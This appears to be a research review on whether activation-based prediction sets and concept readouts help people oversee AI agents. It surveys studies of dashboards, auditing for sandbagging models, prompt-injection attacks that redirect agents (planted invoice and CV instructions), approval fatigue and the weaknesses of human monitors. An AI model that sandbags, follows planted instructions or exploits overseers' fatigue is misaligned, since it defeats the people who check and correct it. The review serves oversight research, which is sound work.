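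error = √( (1/6) × Σ (rating − score)² ), summed over the six traits.

The main analysis compared the ratings after the chat with the average score over the conversation. In the table, a negative *d* means a smaller error.

| Rating | Compared with | Either chart against none | Updating chart against static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Score from the system prompt | −0.49 | — |
| After the chat | Score from the system prompt | −0.34 | not significant |
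| After the chat | Score at the last turn | −0.35 | not significant |
| After the chat | Average score | −0.36 | −0.32 (*p* = .037) |

The gains over no chart are modest but consistent, and on the main measure they came mostly from conversations with a role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more. The advantage of the updating chart is less certain, because its *p*-value of .037 would not be significant after correcting for the three comparisons made after the chat. Using the average score makes sense, since the task asked about the whole conversation, but Karny and colleagues recommend that replications register their hypotheses in advance.

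The study also asked people how well they could predict the model's behaviour. This self-rating rose by 0.41 points on a 7-point scale in the group without a chart (*p* = .046) and did not rise significantly in the groups with one. Trust also rose significantly only in the group without a chart, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier study's suggestion that a chart raises trust. Karny and colleagues conclude that the charts temper overconfidence. That may be right, but a significant rise in one group and no significant rise in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. Because the question asked about people's predictions in general, the answers also can't show whether their confidence in each judgement matched their accuracy.

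### Accuracy measured against the display's own scores

The main problem with the 2026 result is that "accuracy" meant closeness to the same scores the charts displayed. People who deferred to the charts would therefore count as more accurate, even if the charts were wrong.

Participant P224, who had the updating chart, asked a role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 found the replies "very kind and empathetic" and rated their empathy +1, the maximum. The model's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. P224 had looked at the chart but preferred to judge the text, and was among the least accurate eighth of participants. The gap of 1.38 on empathy would produce an overall error of 0.56 even if the other five ratings were perfect. Copying the chart would have given almost no error on empathy.

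Suppose independent readers, shown only the replies, had rated them +0.6. P224 would then have been off by 0.4 and the person who copied the chart by about 1.0, so by that standard the chart would have made people less accurate.

Karny and colleagues argue that the text is not a safe standard either, because a model's internal computation can favor flattering a user even when the flattery doesn't show in its words. If that happened here, a pleasant tone misled P224 and the chart gave a useful warning. To decide between these readings, we would need evidence about P224's chatbot that is independent of both the score and the tone of the replies, and the study has none.

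The first of the researchers' two defences is that participants could not copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than a single turn. That prevents them from copying one number, but they could still defer to the panel by estimating the average by eye, since it plotted a trait's score at every turn. The largest effect in the table comes from the ratings before the chat, when people had the chart beside the form and could copy the scores used to mark them. Karny and colleagues treat that comparison mainly as a check that people understood the chart.

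They also defend the scores by saying they validated them. Claude wrote system prompts that specified each trait at levels from 1 to 10, and the scores followed the specified level closely, with an *R*² of at least 0.90 for all six traits. Three people rated a sample of 60 prompts, and their ratings differed from the specified level by about one point on average. This is good evidence that the scores track the level specified in a system prompt, and much stronger than the validation in the 2025 study, but it doesn't show that the model's replies express the trait at that level.

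A high *R*² also can't establish that a score of zero means neutral, because adding a constant to every score would leave *R*² unchanged. P224's case depends on where neutral falls, since the chart labelled every score below zero "unempathetic". If the true neutral point were −0.5, the same readings would have counted as mildly empathetic.

Validation on system prompts also doesn't cover readings taken mid-conversation. To test those, the researchers simulated users whose messages were meant to bring out each trait. The scores moved in the intended direction, but the sycophancy score for the ordinary assistant moved by only 0.06 on average. The reading is also taken at the end of the user's message, so it may partly reflect what the user wrote. Three of the four participants the paper describes in detail had conversations in which the empathy score went well below zero, on subjects including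 retirement savings, national politics and audiobook work. If the score responds to practical topics, it would be low in such conversations however warm the replies were.

However, one of those three cases supports the readout. Participant P146 had only the static chart, which showed very slight empathy. After a question about retirement accounts, the score dropped to about −0.5 and stayed there. P146 could not see the drop, but described the model as "incredibly robotic and uncaring".

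In the first session, when nobody had a chart, people's ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it. The error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's text misleads people about its internal state. But talking to a chatbot usually teaches people something about how it behaves, so the result could equally mean that the scores describe its behaviour poorly.

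A chart might also reduce the error just by making people's ratings milder. Someone who left all six sliders at zero would have an error equal to the typical size of the scores. If that size is below 0.6, they would beat the average participant without learning anything about the model.

A better test would have people predict an event that the readout doesn't define, such as whether the chatbot will agree with a false statement in its next reply. Labels for that event could also be used to calibrate prediction sets. If the empathy readout often disagreed with independent readers, sets calibrated on those readers' labels would get larger, and P224 might have seen {empathetic, neutral, unempathetic} instead of a definite "unempathetic". Sets calibrated on Claude's requested levels wouldn't reflect this disagreement, because those levels are the original standard. Researchers would also have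 to avoid counting every rating inside a set as correct, since the largest sets would then score best.

### Readouts that users can check against themselves

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier dashboard, TalkTuner. It used probes trained on Llama 2 Chat 13B to read the model's internal representation of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, all of which users already knew about themselves. Beside the chat, the dashboard showed the most likely label for each attribute with a percentage. In one version, users could also change a label, which altered the model's activations and its answers.

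Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used it to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. After six turns, the labels for age, gender and education matched what participants said about themselves 78% of the time. The probes had been 94% to 98% accurate for these attributes on the synthetic conversations used to develop them. Prediction sets calibrated on those conversations would therefore probably have missed their target coverage with real users. Accuracy averaged over all turns was lower for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

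A label that was wrong about the user could still show what the model assumed. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses, so the label apparently matched the model's assumption. In cases like this, the prediction set depends heavily on which label counts as true. Calibrating against users' real gender would tend to produce {female, male}, which would hide a correct reading of the model. Calibrating against the model's assumption would keep {female}, but would first require an independent way to establish that assumption.

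Chen and colleagues could partly do so by testing cause and effect. When they pushed the activations in the direction of the displayed probes, the model's answers changed to suit the new label on 80% to 93% of test questions, as judged by GPT-4. Participants ran similar experiments. When one who had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. Ten linked their trust to whether the labels were right, and several lost trust when changing a label revealed stereotyped answers.

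People found real problems by changing a setting and watching what happened, which is encouraging for overseers who investigate a model. However, the study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and its participants were few and highly educated. For this use, a prediction set would mainly show people which attributes the probe's predictions were uncertain about, and so which ones to try changing first.

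### Concepts that people can see and correct

Studies of concept bottleneck models provide firmer evidence about decisions, because they compare people's answers with the correct ones. A concept bottleneck model detects named concepts in an input, such as a striped chest on a bird, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. If a user corrects a concept, the model updates its prediction.

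*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 people in total. In one, participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow by features such as a white throat. Each person judged ten items, and the model got eight of them right. Participants never learned whether their own answers were correct, which is often true of overseers too.

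| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and six editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts helped compared with no support, but it was not significantly better overall than showing the answer alone in either study. The concepts did seem to prevent some errors. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. In the bird study, people who had editable concepts were both more confident and more accurate than people without help, so their higher confidence is not a sign of overconfidence.

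About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. In the bird study, participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones, so they were selective but left most of the errors alone. Those who edited at least once were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer. They may have been more motivated, although the same comparison showed no benefit for emails. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task feels hard and the concepts are easy to identify. People can see in a photograph whether a bird's chest is striped, whereas "time pressure" in an email is partly a matter of opinion. A concept such as "intends to evade a check" is even harder to verify.

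*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit from correcting concepts in two smaller studies, one testing 12 skin specialists and trainees on images of skin conditions and the other testing 104 other people on games of blackjack. The specialists made 93 edits, only 14 of which changed the model's answer, and those who edited were about as accurate as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). In blackjack, people were more accurate when they saw concepts than when they saw the answer alone, but editing the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy further.

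Furby and colleagues also report signs of misplaced trust. Specialists agreed with the model's first answer on 81.8% of the images whose concepts they did not edit and 65.6% of the images whose concepts they did, while the model was right on 70%. Furby and colleagues infer that editing helps people trust the model to the right degree. It is at least as likely that the specialists edited concepts because they already doubted the answer.

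For a concept that is either present or absent, a prediction set can list one value or both, and listing both flags the concept for the user to check. People left two thirds of the wrong bird concepts uncorrected, so such flags could direct their attention, but only if the model is uncertain about the concepts it gets wrong. If it is confident in a wrong value, the set would list only that value and the user would see no flag. Showing more concepts can also raise the risk that at least one set is wrong. With six concepts at 95% coverage each, the chance that all six sets contain the truth could be as low as 70%. If three concepts are uncertain, the user faces eight possible combinations, which may lead to different answers.

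### Audits by people and by AI systems

Auditors examine a whole model for hidden problems, so they have more time than an overseer who must decide whether to approve a command. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a small team look for models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed in tests. Another team had prepared five models to make this difficult. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could use activation probes as well as transcripts and prompting. They classified one of the five models correctly.

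The probes gave a correct warning about one model but also raised false alarms about harmless ones, and the team found the output hard to read, calibrate and validate. Taylor and colleagues blame the poor result mainly on the other methods, which the auditors relied on too heavily. Because the exercise had only one team and no comparison group without probes, it can't show whether the probes helped. But it shows that skilled people can get a correct warning from a model's internals and not know whether to believe it.

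A prediction set such as {sandbagging, honest} would have made that doubt explicit. However, its coverage would have meant little. The auditors knew the right answers for five simple models from a practice round, but those models were a poor guide to the final five because the opposing team had made little effort to fool the auditors during practice.

Human auditors now also use natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The method requires no labelled examples (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such tools are common in audits before a model's release. During the training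 of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. These discoveries are useful, but there was no comparison group, so we don't know how many problems the same people would have found with other tools, or how often the descriptions misled them.

The descriptions can mislead even when the activation can be rebuilt accurately from them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the check only requires a description to contain enough to regenerate the activation. A description could pass because its gist is right and still include a false detail, which may be the one an auditor cares about. Free text also has no fixed list of alternatives from which to build a prediction set. A team would have to choose a list, such as {expects a grader, does not expect a grader}, and find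 cases with known answers.

Controlled comparisons of auditing tools mostly use AI auditors, and their results are mixed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents equipped with the autoencoders outperformed baselines at investigating a misaligned model. *AuditBench* (2026), which appeared before the autoencoders, found that tools based on activations did worse than the best tools that only converse with the model or have it continue text. Three of these text-only tools identified the hidden behaviour in 52% to 58% of attempts. Activation tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made almost no difference on another. In both studies, researchers had deliberately trained the problem into the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from such models vary with the training method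 and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

Results for AI auditors may not carry over to people either, partly because the two can handle different amounts of information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an AI auditor tried to discover a secret word from a model's activations. One readout was a top-*k* set with *k* = 100, listing the 100 words or word fragments that the activations pointed to most strongly. When the secret word was "gold", many entries were related words or translations. An AI auditor can read the whole list and notice the common theme. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people did worse with a few dozen labels than with a single answer when the photograph was easy, so a list that works well for an AI auditor could be too long for a human overseer.

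## How well people review what agents do

Reviewing an agent's work differs in at least five ways from naming the object in a photograph, and each difference casts doubt on a result from the labelling experiments.

| When reviewing an agent | The labelling result this threatens |
|---|---|
| Steps depend on each other, so the evidence about one may lie far back in the run | People can check every label in a set against what is in front of them |
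| Harm is rare | Sets beat a single answer if more than about a third of cases are hard |
| The overseer seldom learns whether she decided correctly | Sets beat top-three lists among people who saw the right answer after every trial |
| Nobody can list everything that might go wrong | People do better when they must choose from the set |
| She has a few seconds, and other work to do | Sets raise accuracy but do not reliably save time |

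Premise 4 is that sets would still help under these conditions. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well several hundred people review agents' work without concept sets. Many missed serious problems, and the places where their reviews failed show what a set would have had to supply.

### Evidence missing from the request

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so she can't tell from the request that sending the file would break her restriction.

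In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Twenty volunteers used each of four interfaces.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact file, tool and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
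| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with related events linked and the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

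As with the deleted branches, a set over risk levels would not answer the overseer's question. A set over {within the user's limits, outside them} would come closer. But a probe can produce that set only if the agent's activations represent the file as forbidden, and the planted instructions may have prevented that. Even with a correct label, she would still have to find the log entries that explain it.

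Hossain and colleagues also built a monitoring program that tracks which files the agent used to make each new file and compares each request with the user's instructions. It caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps. Without the comparison, it caught 30, and its false alerts in 120 harmless cases rose from 5 to 15. A concept such as "sensitive action" has the same weakness as the program without the comparison, since it leaves out what the user allowed.

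A prediction set could sometimes supply evidence that a reviewer lacks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, 31 of which involved approval prompts that told the user too little. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script. If the agent wrote a script that deletes files, its activations might well represent that fact, and the set could include "deletes files". A program that reads the script might also detect the deletion.

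### Checks that test the wrong thing

People can have all the evidence and still accept a wrong result because the work looks sensible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had guessed the price of a youth ticket because it couldn't find the real price. Three of the six people noticed the guess, but none of those three reached the right answer.

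The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished run. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each type of summary was used with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, and linked to the relevant screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong.

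Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the log, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. People found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the log. With the new interface, they were slightly more confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones (4.7). The effect on confidence is imprecise, with a 95% interval that only just excludes zero.

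These symbols closely resemble prediction sets. A green tick is like the singleton {met}, and a yellow question mark is like {met, not met}. The researchers assigned the symbols by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. A set built from activations would improve on this only if the probe's output were uncertain when the record was wrong. If the model's internal state contained the same mistake, the overseer would see a singleton and could become as overconfident as these participants.

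Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced where people went wrong when reviewing an agent's code. Their 36 participants used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 attempts at these two tasks that had usable results.

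| How far people got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

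People's confidence did not distinguish good reviews from bad ones. They missed the defect in 43 tasks, and rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of them. They spent about six minutes on the tasks where they missed the defect, compared with eleven on the ones they got right.

In 29 tasks, people made only generic checks or none. A set such as {refunds, cancelled charges} could have helped by showing them what to test. However, a model that makes an honest mistake may have no internal sign of it. Ashok and May's probes were poor at predicting whether an answer would be correct for much the same reason. Sets are more likely to help with deliberate shortcuts such as Claude Mythos Preview's workaround, where the activations did contain a signal. In five other tasks, people misread evidence that exposed the defect, and a set might have made them look again.

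In this study, beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share of defects participants fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Seeing their results from the first three before starting the last three may have helped, though practice could explain part of the rise. Their confidence on the defective tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

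### Attention that follows the agent

People supervising an agent tend to look where the agent is working. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this using websites that each contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. The 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on eight others by watching recordings they could pause or skip.

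Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. According to the paper's text, supervision helped with 14 designs, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Some of the gain probably came from Operator, which had avoided more manipulations than the other five agents in an earlier test. Some also came from people who ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected.

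That caution protected people but didn't make them more observant. They said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising the agent and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen or the tab it had opened, and one said, "I did not even see other ones."

A concept readout describes the agent, so it could narrow the overseer's attention further. It might help if the agent's activations represented the manipulation. The agents rarely mentioned the manipulation in their written reasoning, and none recognised more than six of the 16 designs. Their activations may contain more than their text, but Tang and colleagues did not test this. Participants already had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and a prediction set would give them a third thing to watch.

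Warnings can help people notice that an agent has been compromised, but in one study most attacks went unnoticed even with the strongest warning. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. A hidden note in a CV, for instance, made one agent recommend the wrong candidate. People reported something odd in 8.6% of tasks when they saw only a notice at the start, 20% when a reminder appeared beside every response, and 25% when an alert interrupted them if the output looked suspicious. These rates are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives two inconsistent sets of group sizes.

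The alerts worked best when people could check the problem quickly. They raised the rate from 10% to 50% for a web search and from 6% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 8% to 15% for travel bookings, where checking took more work. Concept labels are also hard to check, so a concept set could have a smaller effect, as the travel alerts did.

Participants who missed the attack often reported more trust in the agent after seeing reminders or alerts, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety." Technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other people, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. This need not contradict the programming study, where skill helped, because people in that study knew they had to check the code, while Li and colleagues' participants thought they were simply completing a task.

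### Approval as a habit

Some overseers barely review requests. The website Hyrax reports that, of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test by Anthropic, paid testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and Anthropic's automatic checker stopped 937. Anthropic used the results to justify making the checker the default, and paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files. Still, the difference is very large, and the testers did worse as they saw more prompts.

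Many users turn approval prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 damage reports involved automatic approval. Some users chose this setting because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action, a second reviewed only the actions that an AI filter sent them, and a third began by writing rules for which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about.

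People who had to approve or reject every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones, and took less than eight seconds per action on average. People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They may have felt that the rules had already protected them. The comparison is not fully controlled, because Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, and people in that group saw only the actions their rules sent back to them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

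Some of these approvals may reflect preference rather than carelessness. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to, but few people would mind. A set such as {requested, not requested} could remind users what they had asked for, but it wouldn't help those who no longer read approval prompts.

Habitual approval can also distort the prediction sets themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about agents' permission requests. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect only fatigue. The same warning applies if a team calibrates its sets using overseers' approvals as the true labels for "acceptable action". The sets would reach their target coverage of those labels, but the labels might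 reflect fatigue rather than whether the actions were acceptable.

### How many alarms are real

In the earlier example, where one step in a thousand was harmful, about one alarm in 56 was real. The table extends that example to lower false-alarm rates. It assumes 100,000 steps, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe that catches 90 of them.

| False alarms per safe step | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Chance that a safe 200-step run has at least one |
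|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 90 | 1.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 90 | 8.3% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 47% | 18% |

The last column assumes the steps are independent. If false alarms come in clusters, fewer runs will have any, but those that do will have several. Either way, the average is two per run when the rate is 1%.

Published precision figures can overstate how often a monitor's alerts would be correct where harm is rare, because researchers usually test on data with plenty of harm. In Hossain and colleagues' tests of their monitor, half of the cases were violations and 95.5% of the alerts were correct. If only one case in a thousand were a violation, about 2% of alerts would be correct at the same detection and false-alert rates.

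An overseer who ignores such alarms may be acting sensibly. If allowing a harmful step is 50 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, as assumed earlier, she should stop a step only when its chance of harm is above 2.0%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a flagged step has a 1.8% chance of being harmful, so approving every flagged step would be slightly better than stopping every one. The alarms are useful only if she can investigate them with little effort and tell which are real.

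Sending the reviewer every ambiguous set makes the problem worse. If a fifth of the sets contain more than one label, a 200-step run would produce 40 questions. Answering them would take 22 minutes at 33 seconds each, the time people needed with Hossain and colleagues' best interface. The run would contain 0.2 harmful steps on average, so even if every harmful step had an ambiguous set, only one question in 200 would concern harm.

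Asking only when the set contains "high" is better, but the false-alarm rate in the table is then the share of harmless steps whose sets contain "high".

None of these studies varied how often an alarm about an agent was false, so the evidence on how people react to false alarms is indirect. Salerno and colleagues cite research which found that people paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that vigilance fades very quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so its size is uncertain. With 1.8% of alarms real, an overseer would see an average of 55 false alarms between two real ones.

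Fewer false alarms may not be enough to make people careful. In Yan's study, an AI filter sent ten actions to people for review, including all seven unrequested ones, so 70% of the prompts concerned a real problem. For people who had to review every action, only 39% did. Yet people with the filter approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the other group. The session was too short to produce much fatigue. The prompts also did not recommend a decision, so an explicit warning might have worked better.

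Attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down. If planted text could make a probe uncertain, an attacker could fill a run with harmless but ambiguous steps before the harmful one.

### Judging single steps or whole runs

A prediction set for each step can be used to stop a command before it runs. A set for a whole run, such as {stayed within the request, went beyond it}, gives the overseer far less to read, and a run is more likely than a single step to contain harm. If one step in a thousand is harmful and the steps are independent, 18% of 200-step runs contain at least one harmful step. If a run-level alarm caught 90% of those runs and also went off on 5% of the others, 80% of its alarms would be correct, compared with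 1.8% for a step-level alarm with the same error rates.

That comparison makes the run-level alarm look better than it is, for two reasons. First, harm tends to cluster, because an agent that follows planted instructions may take many bad steps in a row. If each bad run contained 20 harmful steps, only 1% of runs would be bad and 15% of alarms would be real. Second, a 5% false-alarm rate is much harder to achieve per run than per step. A probe that scored 200 independent steps could give false alarms on only 0.026% of them. That would require a higher threshold, so the probe would miss more harm.

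Run-level sets suit violations like the one with the invoices, where each step looks acceptable on its own. They may also suit the way people review. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but approve 97% of permission prompts. Perhaps plans contain more to object to, but users are at least reading many of them.

The disadvantage is delay. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice of when to check as a problem of saving time. Each check costs the user time, but an error that she finds late takes longer to trace and forces the agent to redo more work. If she last confirmed step *i*, and step *k* succeeds with probability *p*ₖ, the chance that the first error comes at step *m* is

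*p*ᵢ₊₁ × *p*ᵢ₊₂ × … × *p*ₘ₋₁ × (1 − *p*ₘ).

The method weights the time needed to trace and redo the work by these probabilities, adds the time spent on checks, and picks the schedule with the lowest expected total. In one example, an agent takes five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every check, diagnosis and repeated step takes the same amount of time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, it is best to check again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

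Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules with 48 people on simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The method assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check and that the agent can redo the work. But people fixed only 39% of the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, and an agent can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. People who follow the schedule that saves the most time can therefore check too late to prevent harm.

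Step-level sets could still be useful after a run-level alarm. Zhou and colleagues' participants usually looked for an error by reading the history from the beginning, and they could instead start at the steps whose sets contained "high". A false alarm at that stage would mean a quick look at a step rather than an interruption. But the overseer needs to see the set before a destructive command runs, so in that case the false-alarm rate determines how often the agent interrupts her.

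## Which display suits which decision

An overseer deciding whether to stop a step has to weigh the chance of harm against how bad each mistake would be. Suppose stopping a harmless step counts as a loss of 1, letting a harmful one through counts as a loss of 20, and correct decisions have no loss. If the chance of harm is *p*, the expected loss is 20*p* for approving the step and 1 − *p* for stopping it. The two are equal at *p* = 1/21, so she should stop the step whenever the chance of harm is above about 4.8%.

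In the worked example of conformal prediction, the probe gave one call probabilities of 0.92 for low risk, 0.02 for medium and 0.06 for high, and the prediction set was {low}. Suppose these probabilities are calibrated and only high-risk calls do harm. The expected loss is then 1.2 for approving the call and 0.94 for stopping it, so the reviewer should stop it, even though the set contains only "low". The set can still have its promised 90% coverage. The problem is that the designer chose the 90% target, which set the cutoff at 0.30, without considering what the reviewer would do with the set.

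A team can avoid this by setting the threshold for including "high" according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. If it includes "high" whenever that label's probability is above 1/21, the set for this call becomes {low, high}, and "high" in a set always means "stop".

A class-conditional target also has to reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose one step in a hundred is high-risk and 95% of those steps get "high" in their sets. A step with "high" in its set then exceeds the 4.8% chance of harm needed to justify stopping only if fewer than about 19% of harmless steps also get the label. If one step in a thousand is high-risk, that limit falls to 1.9%.

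Most overseers can also check a step before deciding. If a check adds a loss of 0.2 and always reveals whether the step is harmful, approving without a check is best below a 1% chance of harm, stopping without one is best above 80%, and checking is best in between. This overseer needs only three messages, which could be the words "approve", "check" and "stop". The sets {low}, {low, high} and {high} could convey the same messages if the team included "high" when its probability is above 1% and "low" when its probability is above 20%. If checks catch only half of the harmful steps, checking is best only between a 2% and about a 7% chance of harm.

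### How much a display can reduce costs

Hullman and colleagues judge a display by how much it lowers an ideal decision maker's expected loss. As an invented example, a run of 1,000 steps has 960 low-risk, 20 medium-risk and 20 high-risk steps, and again only the high-risk ones do harm.

| Steps | Probability of "high" | Harmful steps | Set with a 0.30 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | about 0.5% | 4 | {low} |
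| 100 | 6% | 6 | {low} |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | {low, high} |

Without a display, her best option is to approve everything, for a total loss of 400. If she sees the probabilities, she approves the 880 safest steps and stops the rest, for a loss of 184. If she sees the sets, she can't tell the 6% steps from the safest ones, so she approves both groups, for a loss of 210. The probabilities therefore reduce her loss by 216 and the sets by 190. Lowering the cutoff for "high" to 1/21 removes the difference, because the 6% steps then get {low, high} as well.

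That solution works only for people who lose the same amounts from the same mistakes. Suppose a second overseer loses only 10 from approving a harmful step, so she should stop a step only if its chance of harm is above 9%. With the probabilities, she approves the 6% steps and loses 110. With sets built for the first overseer, she can't tell those steps from the 50% ones, so she stops both groups and loses 144. A team has a good reason to show probabilities if it doesn't know how much its users lose from each mistake, or if those losses differ between users.

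These totals assume an ideal decision maker who knows how often each signal precedes harm. Hullman and colleagues list several other ways people might use a set. The next table applies some of them to the same 1,000 steps, with the 0.30 cutoff. The sets contain the true label 97% of the time.

| How she uses the set | Estimated chance of harm after {low} | After {low, high} | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
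| Knows how often each set precedes harm | 1.0%, approves | 50%, stops | 210 |
| Splits the probability equally among the listed labels | 0%, approves | 50%, stops | 210 |
| Prepares for the worst listed label | no estimate, approves | no estimate, stops | 210 |
| Gives 97% to the listed labels and 3% to the others, in proportion to how common each label is | 1.5%, approves | 2.0%, approves | 400 |
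| Ignores the set | 2.0%, approves | 2.0%, approves | 400 |

The fourth method uses both the stated coverage and the base rates, but it does not account for how rarely "high" appears in a set unless the probe has found something. A reviewer who uses it therefore approves all 20 steps with {low, high}, including the 10 that are harmful, and does no better than someone who never looks at the display. Hullman and colleagues find no single best procedure for using prediction sets, although one exists for calibrated probabilities.

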